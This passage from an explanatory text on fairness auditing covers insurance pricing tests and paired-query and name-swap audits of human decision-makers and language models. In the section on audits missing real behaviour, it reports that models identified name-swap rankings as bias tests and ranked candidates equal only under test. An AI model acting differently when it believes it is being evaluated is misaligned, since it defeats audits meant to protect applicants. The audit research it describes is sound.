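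The argument is weaker for a small lender, which would fail because it has few customers. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* avoids this with a third verdict, "Insufficient Information", for intervals that lie partly inside and partly outside the tolerance. That seems the right verdict in most cases for a band of 400 women and 400 men. The best test also depends on how the result will be used. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) distinguishes certifying a violation from early screening, where missing a serious disparity may do more harm than an unnecessary warning.

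### Nine insurers in California

In April 2017 the news organization ProPublica and the magazine Consumer Reports published an investigation into whether car insurers charged more in minority neighborhoods than the risk there justified. Ritov and colleagues used the same data as the test case for conditional parity. Their file contains 98,441 quotes for one imaginary driver, a 30-year-old teacher with excellent credit and no accidents who drives a 2016 Toyota Camry 13,000 miles a year. For any one insurer, only her zip code varies.

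Here the decision D is the premium, and the protected attribute A is the minority share of the zip code's population. The covariate X is the zip code's average loss, which is the amount insurers paid there in liability claims divided by the number of cars they insured. Ritov and colleagues used the KCI to test whether premiums were independent of minority share given average loss.

They then repeated the test with a yes-or-no attribute, whether California classifies the zip code as "underserved". In these zip codes, at least two-thirds of residents are minorities, income is below the median and many drivers are uninsured. The data cover 1,648 California zip codes, of which 145 are underserved.

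ProPublica had used a different method, described in *How We Examined Racial Discrimination in Auto Insurance Prices*. For each company, its reporters fitted two flexible curves of premium against average loss, one for underserved zip codes and one for the rest. They compared the average predicted premiums in zip codes with losses above $250 per car, where the two kinds of area had similar average losses. The last column of the table gives their results for the companies in each insurance group.

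| Insurer | p-value, minority share | p-value, underserved or not | Premium in risky underserved areas, compared with similar areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allstate | < 0.001 | < 0.001 | 2% lower |
| Berkshire Hathaway (Geico) | 0.488 | 0.456 | 3% higher |
| Farmers | < 0.001 | < 0.001 | 7% higher |
| Liberty Mutual | < 0.001 | < 0.001 | 12% to 33% higher |
| Mercury | 0.925 | 0.648 | 2% higher |
| Nationwide | < 0.001 | < 0.001 | 10% to 14% higher |
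| Progressive | < 0.001 | 0.365 | 5% to 7% higher |
| State Farm | < 0.001 | < 0.001 | 6% higher |
| USAA | < 0.001 | < 0.001 | 18% to 19% higher |

Seven of the nine insurers failed the test with minority share. So did every insurer that Ritov and colleagues tested in Texas and in Illinois outside Chicago.

The p-values don't measure how much more anyone pays. Allstate and Liberty Mutual have the same p-values, though Liberty Mutual had the largest disparity in ProPublica's analysis and Allstate charged slightly less in risky underserved areas. The KCI tests for dependence of any kind, so a failure doesn't show which group pays more. The two passes don't establish parity for Geico and Mercury either. Their estimated differences of 2% or 3% are small, but an equivalence test would require a tolerance and a confidence interval for each.

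### Splitting a continuous attribute in two

Progressive failed when the attribute was minority share and passed when it was underserved status. These results don't conflict. If premiums are independent of minority share given average loss, they are also independent of anything computed from minority share, such as whether it exceeds 50%. But given average loss, premiums can be independent of whether the share exceeds 50% and still depend on the share itself.

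Suppose that, among zip codes with the same average loss, an insurer charges $500 where the minority share is below 25%, $540 between 25% and 50%, $500 between 50% and 75%, and $540 above that. If each range contains the same number of zip codes, splitting them at 50% gives two groups with identical distributions of premiums. Yet within each group, premiums are $40 higher in the zip codes with the higher minority share.

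The underserved label also leaves out about two thirds of the zip codes with a minority share above 60%, so nearly 300 mostly minority zip codes end up in the comparison group. If an insurer charges more in those too, the difference between the groups shrinks.

Ritov and colleagues also tried dividing the zip codes at different minority shares, with these results for Progressive:

| Cut-off | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% |
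|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p-value | 0.297 | 0.778 | 0.698 | 0.002 | < 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.110 | 0.061 | 0.009 |

Progressive passes with a cut-off of 70% and fails with one of 50%, so the company and a critic could each choose the cut-off that suits them. The smallest p-value stays below 0.01 after a Bonferroni correction for the nine cut-offs, so the failure isn't just a result of trying several. An auditor with a continuous attribute should normally test it without splitting it at a cut-off, and then plot how premiums change with it. If a law or regulation sets a cut-off, the auditor can report that comparison as well.

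### A difference of about three dollars

Ritov and colleagues estimated the size of the disparity for one insurer, USAA's subsidiary Garrison, and only for the property damage part of its premium. The file doesn't record the race of Garrison's customers, so they inferred the racial mix from each zip code's population. They also assumed that Garrison insures equally many cars everywhere, which they acknowledge is unrealistic. On average, white customers paid $1.54 less than average loss would predict, and minority customers paid $1.65 more. Within each group, these differences had a standard deviation of more than $25.

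The regression behind these figures had coefficients significant at the 0.001 level. A regulator with a tolerance of $10, for example, might conclude that a difference of $3.19 needs no fixing. But ProPublica found that Garrison charged 19% more in risky underserved areas, which sounds like a serious disparity.

Both estimates can be right because they average over different things. ProPublica's ratio is for liability premiums, which include bodily injury as well as property damage, and it covers only high-loss zip codes. The dollar figures also include the zip codes where Garrison's prices may differ very little.

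They also compare people, while ProPublica compared places. Suppose one zip code is 70% minority and its premiums are $10 higher than its risk predicts, while another of the same size is 30% minority and its premiums are $10 lower. The difference between the zip codes is $20. But some white drivers live in the first and some minority drivers live in the second, so minority drivers pay $4 more than predicted on average and white drivers pay $4 less, a difference of $8. The $20 figure is relevant to whether insurers price neighborhoods fairly, and the $8 figure to how much the pricing costs minority drivers.

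A later audit in Washington, DC, examined policyholders instead of zip codes. The city's insurance regulator, the Department of Insurance, Securities and Banking (DISB), had no records of policyholders' race, so it estimated race from names and addresses. According to Carrier Management (2024), the audit found that Black drivers paid about 1.46 times as much as white drivers, and the industry quickly claimed that the study confirmed its prices aren't based on race. The ratio doesn't hold risk fixed, so it supports neither side. DISB's *Report on Market Conduct Examination* acknowledges that systemic problems may cause higher losses that are correlated with race.

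### Possible false alarms

The California p-values are probably less reliable than they look. In later experiments, the KCI sometimes raised too many false alarms, and Ritov and colleagues report no check of its false alarm rate on these data. The two passes show that the test didn't reject parity in every case. A proper check would run it on simulated premiums that depend only on average loss.

The simulated premiums should be similar in neighboring zip codes, because insurers group zip codes into rating territories. If an insurer made 200 separate pricing choices and the test treats them as 1,648, the p-values will be far too small.

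Average loss is also a rough measure of the risk an insurer faces. It combines losses from all insurers, and California's figures covered 2007 to 2011, well before the quotes. Controlling for average loss could therefore leave a gap even if an insurer charges only for risk, as with the faulty income records in the loan example.

ProPublica could check this for one company. Nationwide had disclosed its own losses by zip code in a rate filing, and their correlation with the state's figures was only 0.43. ProPublica found a disparity of 21% for Nationwide's subsidiary Allied using Nationwide's losses, and 14% using the state's. This is some evidence that the state data had not created the disparity. But a single company has few claims in many zip codes, so its losses are noisy too, and controlling for a noisier measure of risk can leave a larger false gap.

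### The industry's reply

James Lynch, chief actuary of the Insurance Information Institute, a trade group, made a more basic objection in *I.I.I.: Why ProPublica Auto Insurance Report Is Inaccurate, Unfair and Irresponsible* (Insurance Journal, 2017). ProPublica compared the premium for one driver with the average loss for all drivers in the zip code. Lynch imagines two zip codes that differ only in how much people drive. In the first, everyone drives 10,000 miles a year and costs $200 to insure. In the second, which is mostly minority, everyone drives 5,000 miles and costs $100. A fair insurer would charge a 10,000-mile driver $200 in both. Dividing that premium by the average loss gives 1 in the first zip code and 2 in the second, which looks like discrimination.

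In a response printed in Carrier Management (2017), ProPublica and Consumer Reports pointed out that they had compared zip codes with similar accident costs. Lynch's two zip codes have different costs, so their method wouldn't have compared them. The two organizations had also repeated the analysis for more than 40 driver profiles, with consistent results.

The objection applies again after a small change to the example. Suppose people in the minority zip code drive 5,000 miles a year on dangerous roads, at a cost of 4 cents a mile, and people in the other zip code drive 10,000 miles on safer roads, at 2 cents a mile. The average loss is $200 in both. But the teacher, who drives 13,000 miles, would cost $520 to insure in the minority zip code and $260 in the other. An insurer that charged exactly those amounts would fail both ProPublica's comparison and the KCI. Trying other profiles doesn't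 solve this, because each one is still compared with the same average loss.

This could explain the disparities only if drivers in minority areas were lower-risk than drivers in other areas with the same average loss. The Missouri Department of Insurance's *Private Passenger Automobile Insurance* (2018) suggests the opposite. Insurers put 38% of policies in their higher-risk classes where minorities were over 80% of the population, compared with 25% where minorities were under 20%. These classes reflect past claims and driving offenses, among other things. If they are accurate, a minority area probably has safer roads than another area with the same average loss, so a careful driver should pay less there. In Missouri, ProPublica found that 21 of 25 companies had disparities that risk didn't appear to justify. The classes may not capture mileage, though, so Lynch's explanation remains possible.

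The department nevertheless rejected ProPublica's study, saying it "got the analysis entirely wrong". The department's main evidence is the loss ratio, the share of premiums that insurers pay out in claims. Overcharging an area should lower its loss ratio. In Missouri, the liability loss ratio rose with minority share, from 62.5% in the areas with the fewest minority residents to 70.1% in those with the most.

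This is good evidence that Missouri's insurers as a whole did not overcharge minority areas relative to their losses. It doesn't show that every kind of driver paid a fair price. Suppose half the drivers in an area cost $200 to insure and half cost $600. An insurer that charges them $300 and $500 has the same loss ratio as one that charges $200 and $600, but its careful drivers pay 50% too much. ProPublica's teacher was a careful driver. The loss ratios also combine all the companies, so overcharging by one company might not show up in them.

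Insurers also reply that they can't discriminate by race because they don't know their customers' race. PCI's *Insurance Premiums are Based on Risk of Loss*, a statement from another trade group, says companies never collect or use that information. But this only establishes functional blindness, and a blind rule can still produce a racial disparity that differences in risk don't justify.

California's regulators found something like this at Nationwide and USAA and made both adjust their rates in September 2017, according to Consumer Watchdog's *California Regulators Require Auto Insurers To Adjust Rates*. The regulators had first dismissed ProPublica's methodology as flawed, but later used it to develop a new way of reviewing rate filings. State law lets insurers combine neighboring zip codes when data are sparse, which happens mostly in rural areas with largely white populations. Some risky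 rural zip codes had received lower risk ratings, and therefore lower premiums, than the state's accident data warranted, so at least part of the disparity came from undercharging largely white areas.

The regulators said the changes would largely remove the disparities at both companies, though a spokeswoman said ProPublica's analysis had revealed no "valid legal issues". Nationwide denied any connection with ProPublica's findings, and USAA said the state had approved its earlier rates. The state chose not to investigate whether drivers had overpaid in the past, and Consumers Union (2017) criticized that decision in a letter to the department. The failed tests had pointed to a real fault in these two insurers' pricing, but regulators identified it by examining how the companies had grouped their zip codes.

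## When the auditor can query the rule or run an experiment

Suppose software makes the bank's decisions, and the bank lets the auditor submit made-up applications. The auditor can enter an income of $41,203.17 twice, once for a woman and once for a man, and compare the decisions. The impossibility theorem no longer applies, because the auditor doesn't need to find two real applicants who match. The auditor also fills in every field, so the two applications can't differ in something unrecorded, such as savings.

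### Paired queries

If the software always gives the same answer to the same application, a single pair of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex but get different answers proves that its decisions depend on sex.

A run of matching answers is weaker evidence. Suppose the auditor draws 3,000 profiles at random, submits each one as a woman and as a man, and never gets a different answer. If a share q of such profiles would get different answers, the chance of finding none is

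(1 − q)^3000.

This equals 5% when q is about 0.001, so the auditor can say with 95% confidence that fewer than one profile in 1,000 would differ. The bound requires no assumption about how approval varies with income, but it applies only to profiles drawn the same way. If 1% of the profiles describe self-employed people, the auditor has tested only about 30 such profiles, and the bank could still treat nearly 10% of self-employed applicants differently.

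Well-chosen queries can find a disparity faster than random ones. If a higher credit score never hurts an applicant, the auditor can find the lowest score at which the software approves a particular man by repeatedly halving the range of scores. With 551 possible scores, ten queries are enough, and ten more find the cut-off for an otherwise identical woman. If the two cut-offs are one point apart and the auditor instead tests the man and woman at the same random score, with every score equally likely, only one pair in 551 would reveal the disparity on average.

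If the rule randomizes, two versions of a profile can get different decisions by chance, so the auditor has to submit each version many times and compare approval rates. At a single profile with an approval rate near 50%, the auditor needs about 390 queries of each version for an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point gap. Spreading the queries over many profiles gives a good estimate of the average gap, but gaps in opposite directions can cancel out in that average.

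Language models usually randomize their answers. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) warns that some do so even at temperature zero, the setting meant to make answers repeatable. This noise is easy to misjudge. An early draft of *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) compared scores for names from six groups and reported a substantial disparity because the spread across the groups was about 2.4 times the difference between two identical runs. But even with no disparity, the range of six random draws is on average about 2.25 times the difference between two. A fair comparison would use the spread across six runs of the same application.

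### Applications with a randomized name

Researchers who study human decisions send employers similar applications, because an employer would notice the same résumé arriving twice under different names. They assign the names at random, so nothing else on the applications differs by race except by chance.

For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) sent more than 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large companies. They chose up to 125 entry-level jobs at each company and aimed to send four pairs of applications to each job, with one distinctively Black name and one distinctively white name in each pair. They also randomized other details, such as age and education. Within 30 days, employers had contacted 25.1% of the applicants with white names and 23.0% of those with Black names.

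The average gap between men and women was close to zero, but some companies favored men and others favored women. The standard deviation of the gender gap across companies was 2.7 percentage points.

Kline and colleagues identified 23 companies as discriminating against Black applicants, and expected about one of these to be a false alarm. The other 85 may still discriminate, because each company received at most about 1,000 applications, and a simple comparison of 500 with 500 would reliably detect only gaps of about 7.6 percentage points or more. Comparing applications to the same job makes somewhat smaller gaps detectable.

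An experiment can randomize the covariates too. *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs* (Braun, Bushnell and colleagues, 2026) describes 36,880 applications from fictitious new graduates. Black men's callback rates were 5.1 percentage points below white men's for management jobs and 1.7 points below for office and administrative jobs. The researchers randomly assigned some applicants a sales internship. It narrowed the gap between white men and everyone else by about four points in jobs where employers can screen applicants mostly by verifiable criteria, but not in jobs that depend more on subjective judgment. This would be hard to establish from ordinary hiring records, because people with internships differ from other applicants in many ways.

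### Masking race in case files

Researchers can also hide race from the decision-maker. If prosecutors treat Black and white suspects differently because of race, the difference should shrink when they can't see a suspect's race.

*Blind Justice* (Chohlas-Wood, Nudell and colleagues, 2021) describes a trial of race-blind review in the district attorney's office of a large US county. Software removed race, hair and eye color, names and locations from police reports. A prosecutor read the masked report and recorded a preliminary decision, then read the full file a day or two later, made the final decision and had to explain any change.

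The researchers randomly selected up to 20 felony cases a day for masking. But a supervisor could reassign cases and prosecutors could skip the masked review, so the researchers treated the results as a quasi-experiment and adjusted for differences between the cases. Prosecutors completed just over 400 masked reviews. The table shows the share of suspects they finally charged, before any adjustment.

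| Suspects | With masked review | Without masked review |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 52% | 56% |
| Hispanic | 68% | 51% |
| White | 55% | 49% |
| All | 57% | 52% |

Prosecutors charged Black suspects seven percentage points more often than white suspects without masking, and three points less often with it. After adjustment, masking multiplied the odds of a charge, relative to white suspects, by 0.7 for Black suspects (95% interval 0.4 to 1.3) and by 1.5 for Hispanic suspects (0.8 to 2.8). Chohlas-Wood and colleagues conclude that masking didn't substantially change charging rates, and they had found little sign of unequal treatment in the office's earlier decisions. But the pilot on its own had too few masked cases to distinguish a large effect from none. Masking also couldn't remove race from the final decision, because prosecutors had seen the full file by then.

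*Race and Class*, an earlier experiment, changed the defendant's race in written case descriptions and asked prosecutors how they would charge. According to Chohlas-Wood and colleagues, it found no evidence of racial bias. This design lets researchers control everything in the case description, but prosecutors may answer a hypothetical question more carefully than they handle a real case.

### Switching names for a language model

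Language models are easier to audit because one résumé doesn't affect the response to the next unless someone includes both in the request. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models on 24,024 pairs of candidates for real job postings. The candidates in each pair differed only in their names, and the model had to answer "yes" or "no" to a phone interview. The table shows results for five of the models. A positive gap means the model favored white names.

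| Model | Released | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | +2.12 |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | −0.61 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | −3.01 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | November 2024 | −0.16 (not significant) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | −0.14 (not significant) |

The oldest model had almost the same gap as the human employers in Kline and colleagues' experiment. Of the 13 newer models, nine favored Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, though two of those results are no longer statistically significant after correcting for testing 14 models. The other four showed no clear gap.

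These averages understate how often a new name changed the answer. Llama-3.1-8B gave different answers in 15% of pairs, five times its average gap. Some of these differences may come from particular names or from random variation, and testing pairs of white names would show how much.

Vohra and Ravikiran tested five recent models on a smaller set of profiles, using 40,726 requests that covered hiring, lending and medical triage. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction. In hiring, the gap in shortlisting was −0.2 points, with a 95% interval from −0.5 to +0.2. When the models ranked candidates side by side, being listed first raised a candidate's rank by 0.11 positions, an effect comparable to or larger than any demographic effect in the study. An auditor who always listed the white candidate first could therefore mistake the effect of order for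 racial bias.

### Inspecting the rule and its inputs

Inspecting the code can settle questions that queries can only partly answer. If the bank's code calculates a score from income, debt and credit history and never reads the sex field, the software is functionally blind at every x, including those nobody has tried. The code also shows which inputs the software uses, so the auditor can find out that savings are missing from the file. Inspection works well for a short scorecard, but a language model has no single coefficient for sex, so the auditor still has to rely mainly on queries.

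The auditor also needs to check the rule's inputs, because a rule that never receives a person's race may receive other information that reveals it. California requires prosecutors to make an initial charging decision from reports without names, skin color or mentions of race. Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood measured how much racial information this leaves, using 1,445 police reports, in *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* (2026). They had a language model score each report for clues about race, then used the scores to predict whether the arrested person was white.

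Given one white and one non-white person arrested in the same county, predictions from the full reports ranked the pair correctly 82% of the time. Removing the clues that the law covers lowered this to 70%, and also removing locations and more physical details lowered it to 63%. Predictions from only the basic facts that prosecutors must know anyway, such as the alleged offense, were correct 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. So the state could hide considerably more than it does. These figures measure what prosecutors could infer, not whether they act on it. Walia and colleagues have completed a randomized trial of the effect on charging, but their September 2026 paper doesn't report the results.

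### What a switched name or group can miss

Switching A doesn't change any of the proxies for it in X, so a rule that uses those proxies can pass the test. *Assessing Classifier Fairness with Collider Bias* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of software that passes because it predicts salaries from suburb instead of race, even though more of the white people live in the suburb with the higher predictions.

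The auditor could switch the suburb along with the race. Leavitt (2026), in *Which Effect of Race?*, argues that this also measures an effect of race, and that researchers have to choose which traits to hold fixed and which to let vary as they do in each group. The choice can change the finding. In Leavitt's reanalysis of a campaign experiment, Hispanic voters showed no detectable preference for a Hispanic candidate when the candidates' other traits had the same distribution across ethnic groups, but a clear preference when those traits varied with ethnicity. An auditor who runs an experiment therefore still has to decide what belongs in X.

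Holding everything else fixed can also produce unusual profiles. Leavitt discusses a file about a white man arrested in Brownsville, a low-income and largely Black part of Brooklyn. A prosecutor might react to that combination in a way that reveals little about typical cases. Randomly combining incomes, debts and jobs can produce even more unusual profiles.

Names also pose a problem because they signal social class and familiarity as well as race. Morla and colleagues checked which class and race models associated with the names in their study, and found that the two were correlated. But Kline and colleagues found no significant differences in contact rates among first names within the same race and sex, which suggests that employers responded mainly to race.

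Adding more cues makes the signal stronger and the result harder to interpret. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, changed names, titles, pronouns and descriptive words on 2,484 résumés. Five language models estimated average salaries 1% to 2.8% higher for the male versions. But the male versions used words like "decisive" and the female versions words like "empathetic". In a follow-up that gave both versions the same wording, the name, title and pronouns accounted for a third to three-fifths of the gap in the cases where they had a detectable effect.

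A system may also behave differently in an audit than in use. Vohra and Ravikiran had models rank identical candidates with different names. When asked the purpose of the request, the models described it as a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. They also ranked the candidates equal every time, which made the comparison uninformative, so Vohra and Ravikiran had to disguise the test by varying the candidates' qualifications. Keita and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Karvonen and Marks in which simple instructions against bias stopped working once the prompts included realistic context, and interview rates then favored Black and female candidates by up to 12 points. An audit of a bare model with a one-line prompt is therefore weak evidence about a company's finished product. Audits of human employers have a similar gap, since they usually stop at the first contact and can't detect bias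 in interviews or job offers.

### Effects on real applicants

Paired queries measure what a rule would do to the profiles the auditor chose. Suppose a bank refuses women, but not men, whose debts exceed their income. If 20% of the auditor's made-up profiles have debts that large, the decisions will differ in 20% of the pairs. If only 2% of the 50,000 women who actually apply are in that position, the rule denies loans to 1,000 women, not the 10,000 that the 20% rate would suggest.

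Kline and colleagues' 2.1-point estimate has the same limitation. It doesn't measure how many contacts real Black applicants lose, because many have less distinctive names and some may avoid the companies that discriminate most.

Decision records cover the people who actually applied and include the effects of every proxy, but an auditor can't always separate those effects from the effect of group membership. The auditor can do so when subset ignorability and overlap hold. Under those conditions, Gaebler and colleagues use the records to estimate the effect that an experiment would measure by changing the race stated in incident reports after the arrest.

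An auditor who has both the records and access to the software can resubmit each woman's application with the sex changed to male. Suppose the women's approval rate is 12 percentage points below the men's, and this change raises it by 2 points. Then 2 of the 12 points come from the software's direct use of sex, and the other 10 come from differences between the women's and men's other characteristics.
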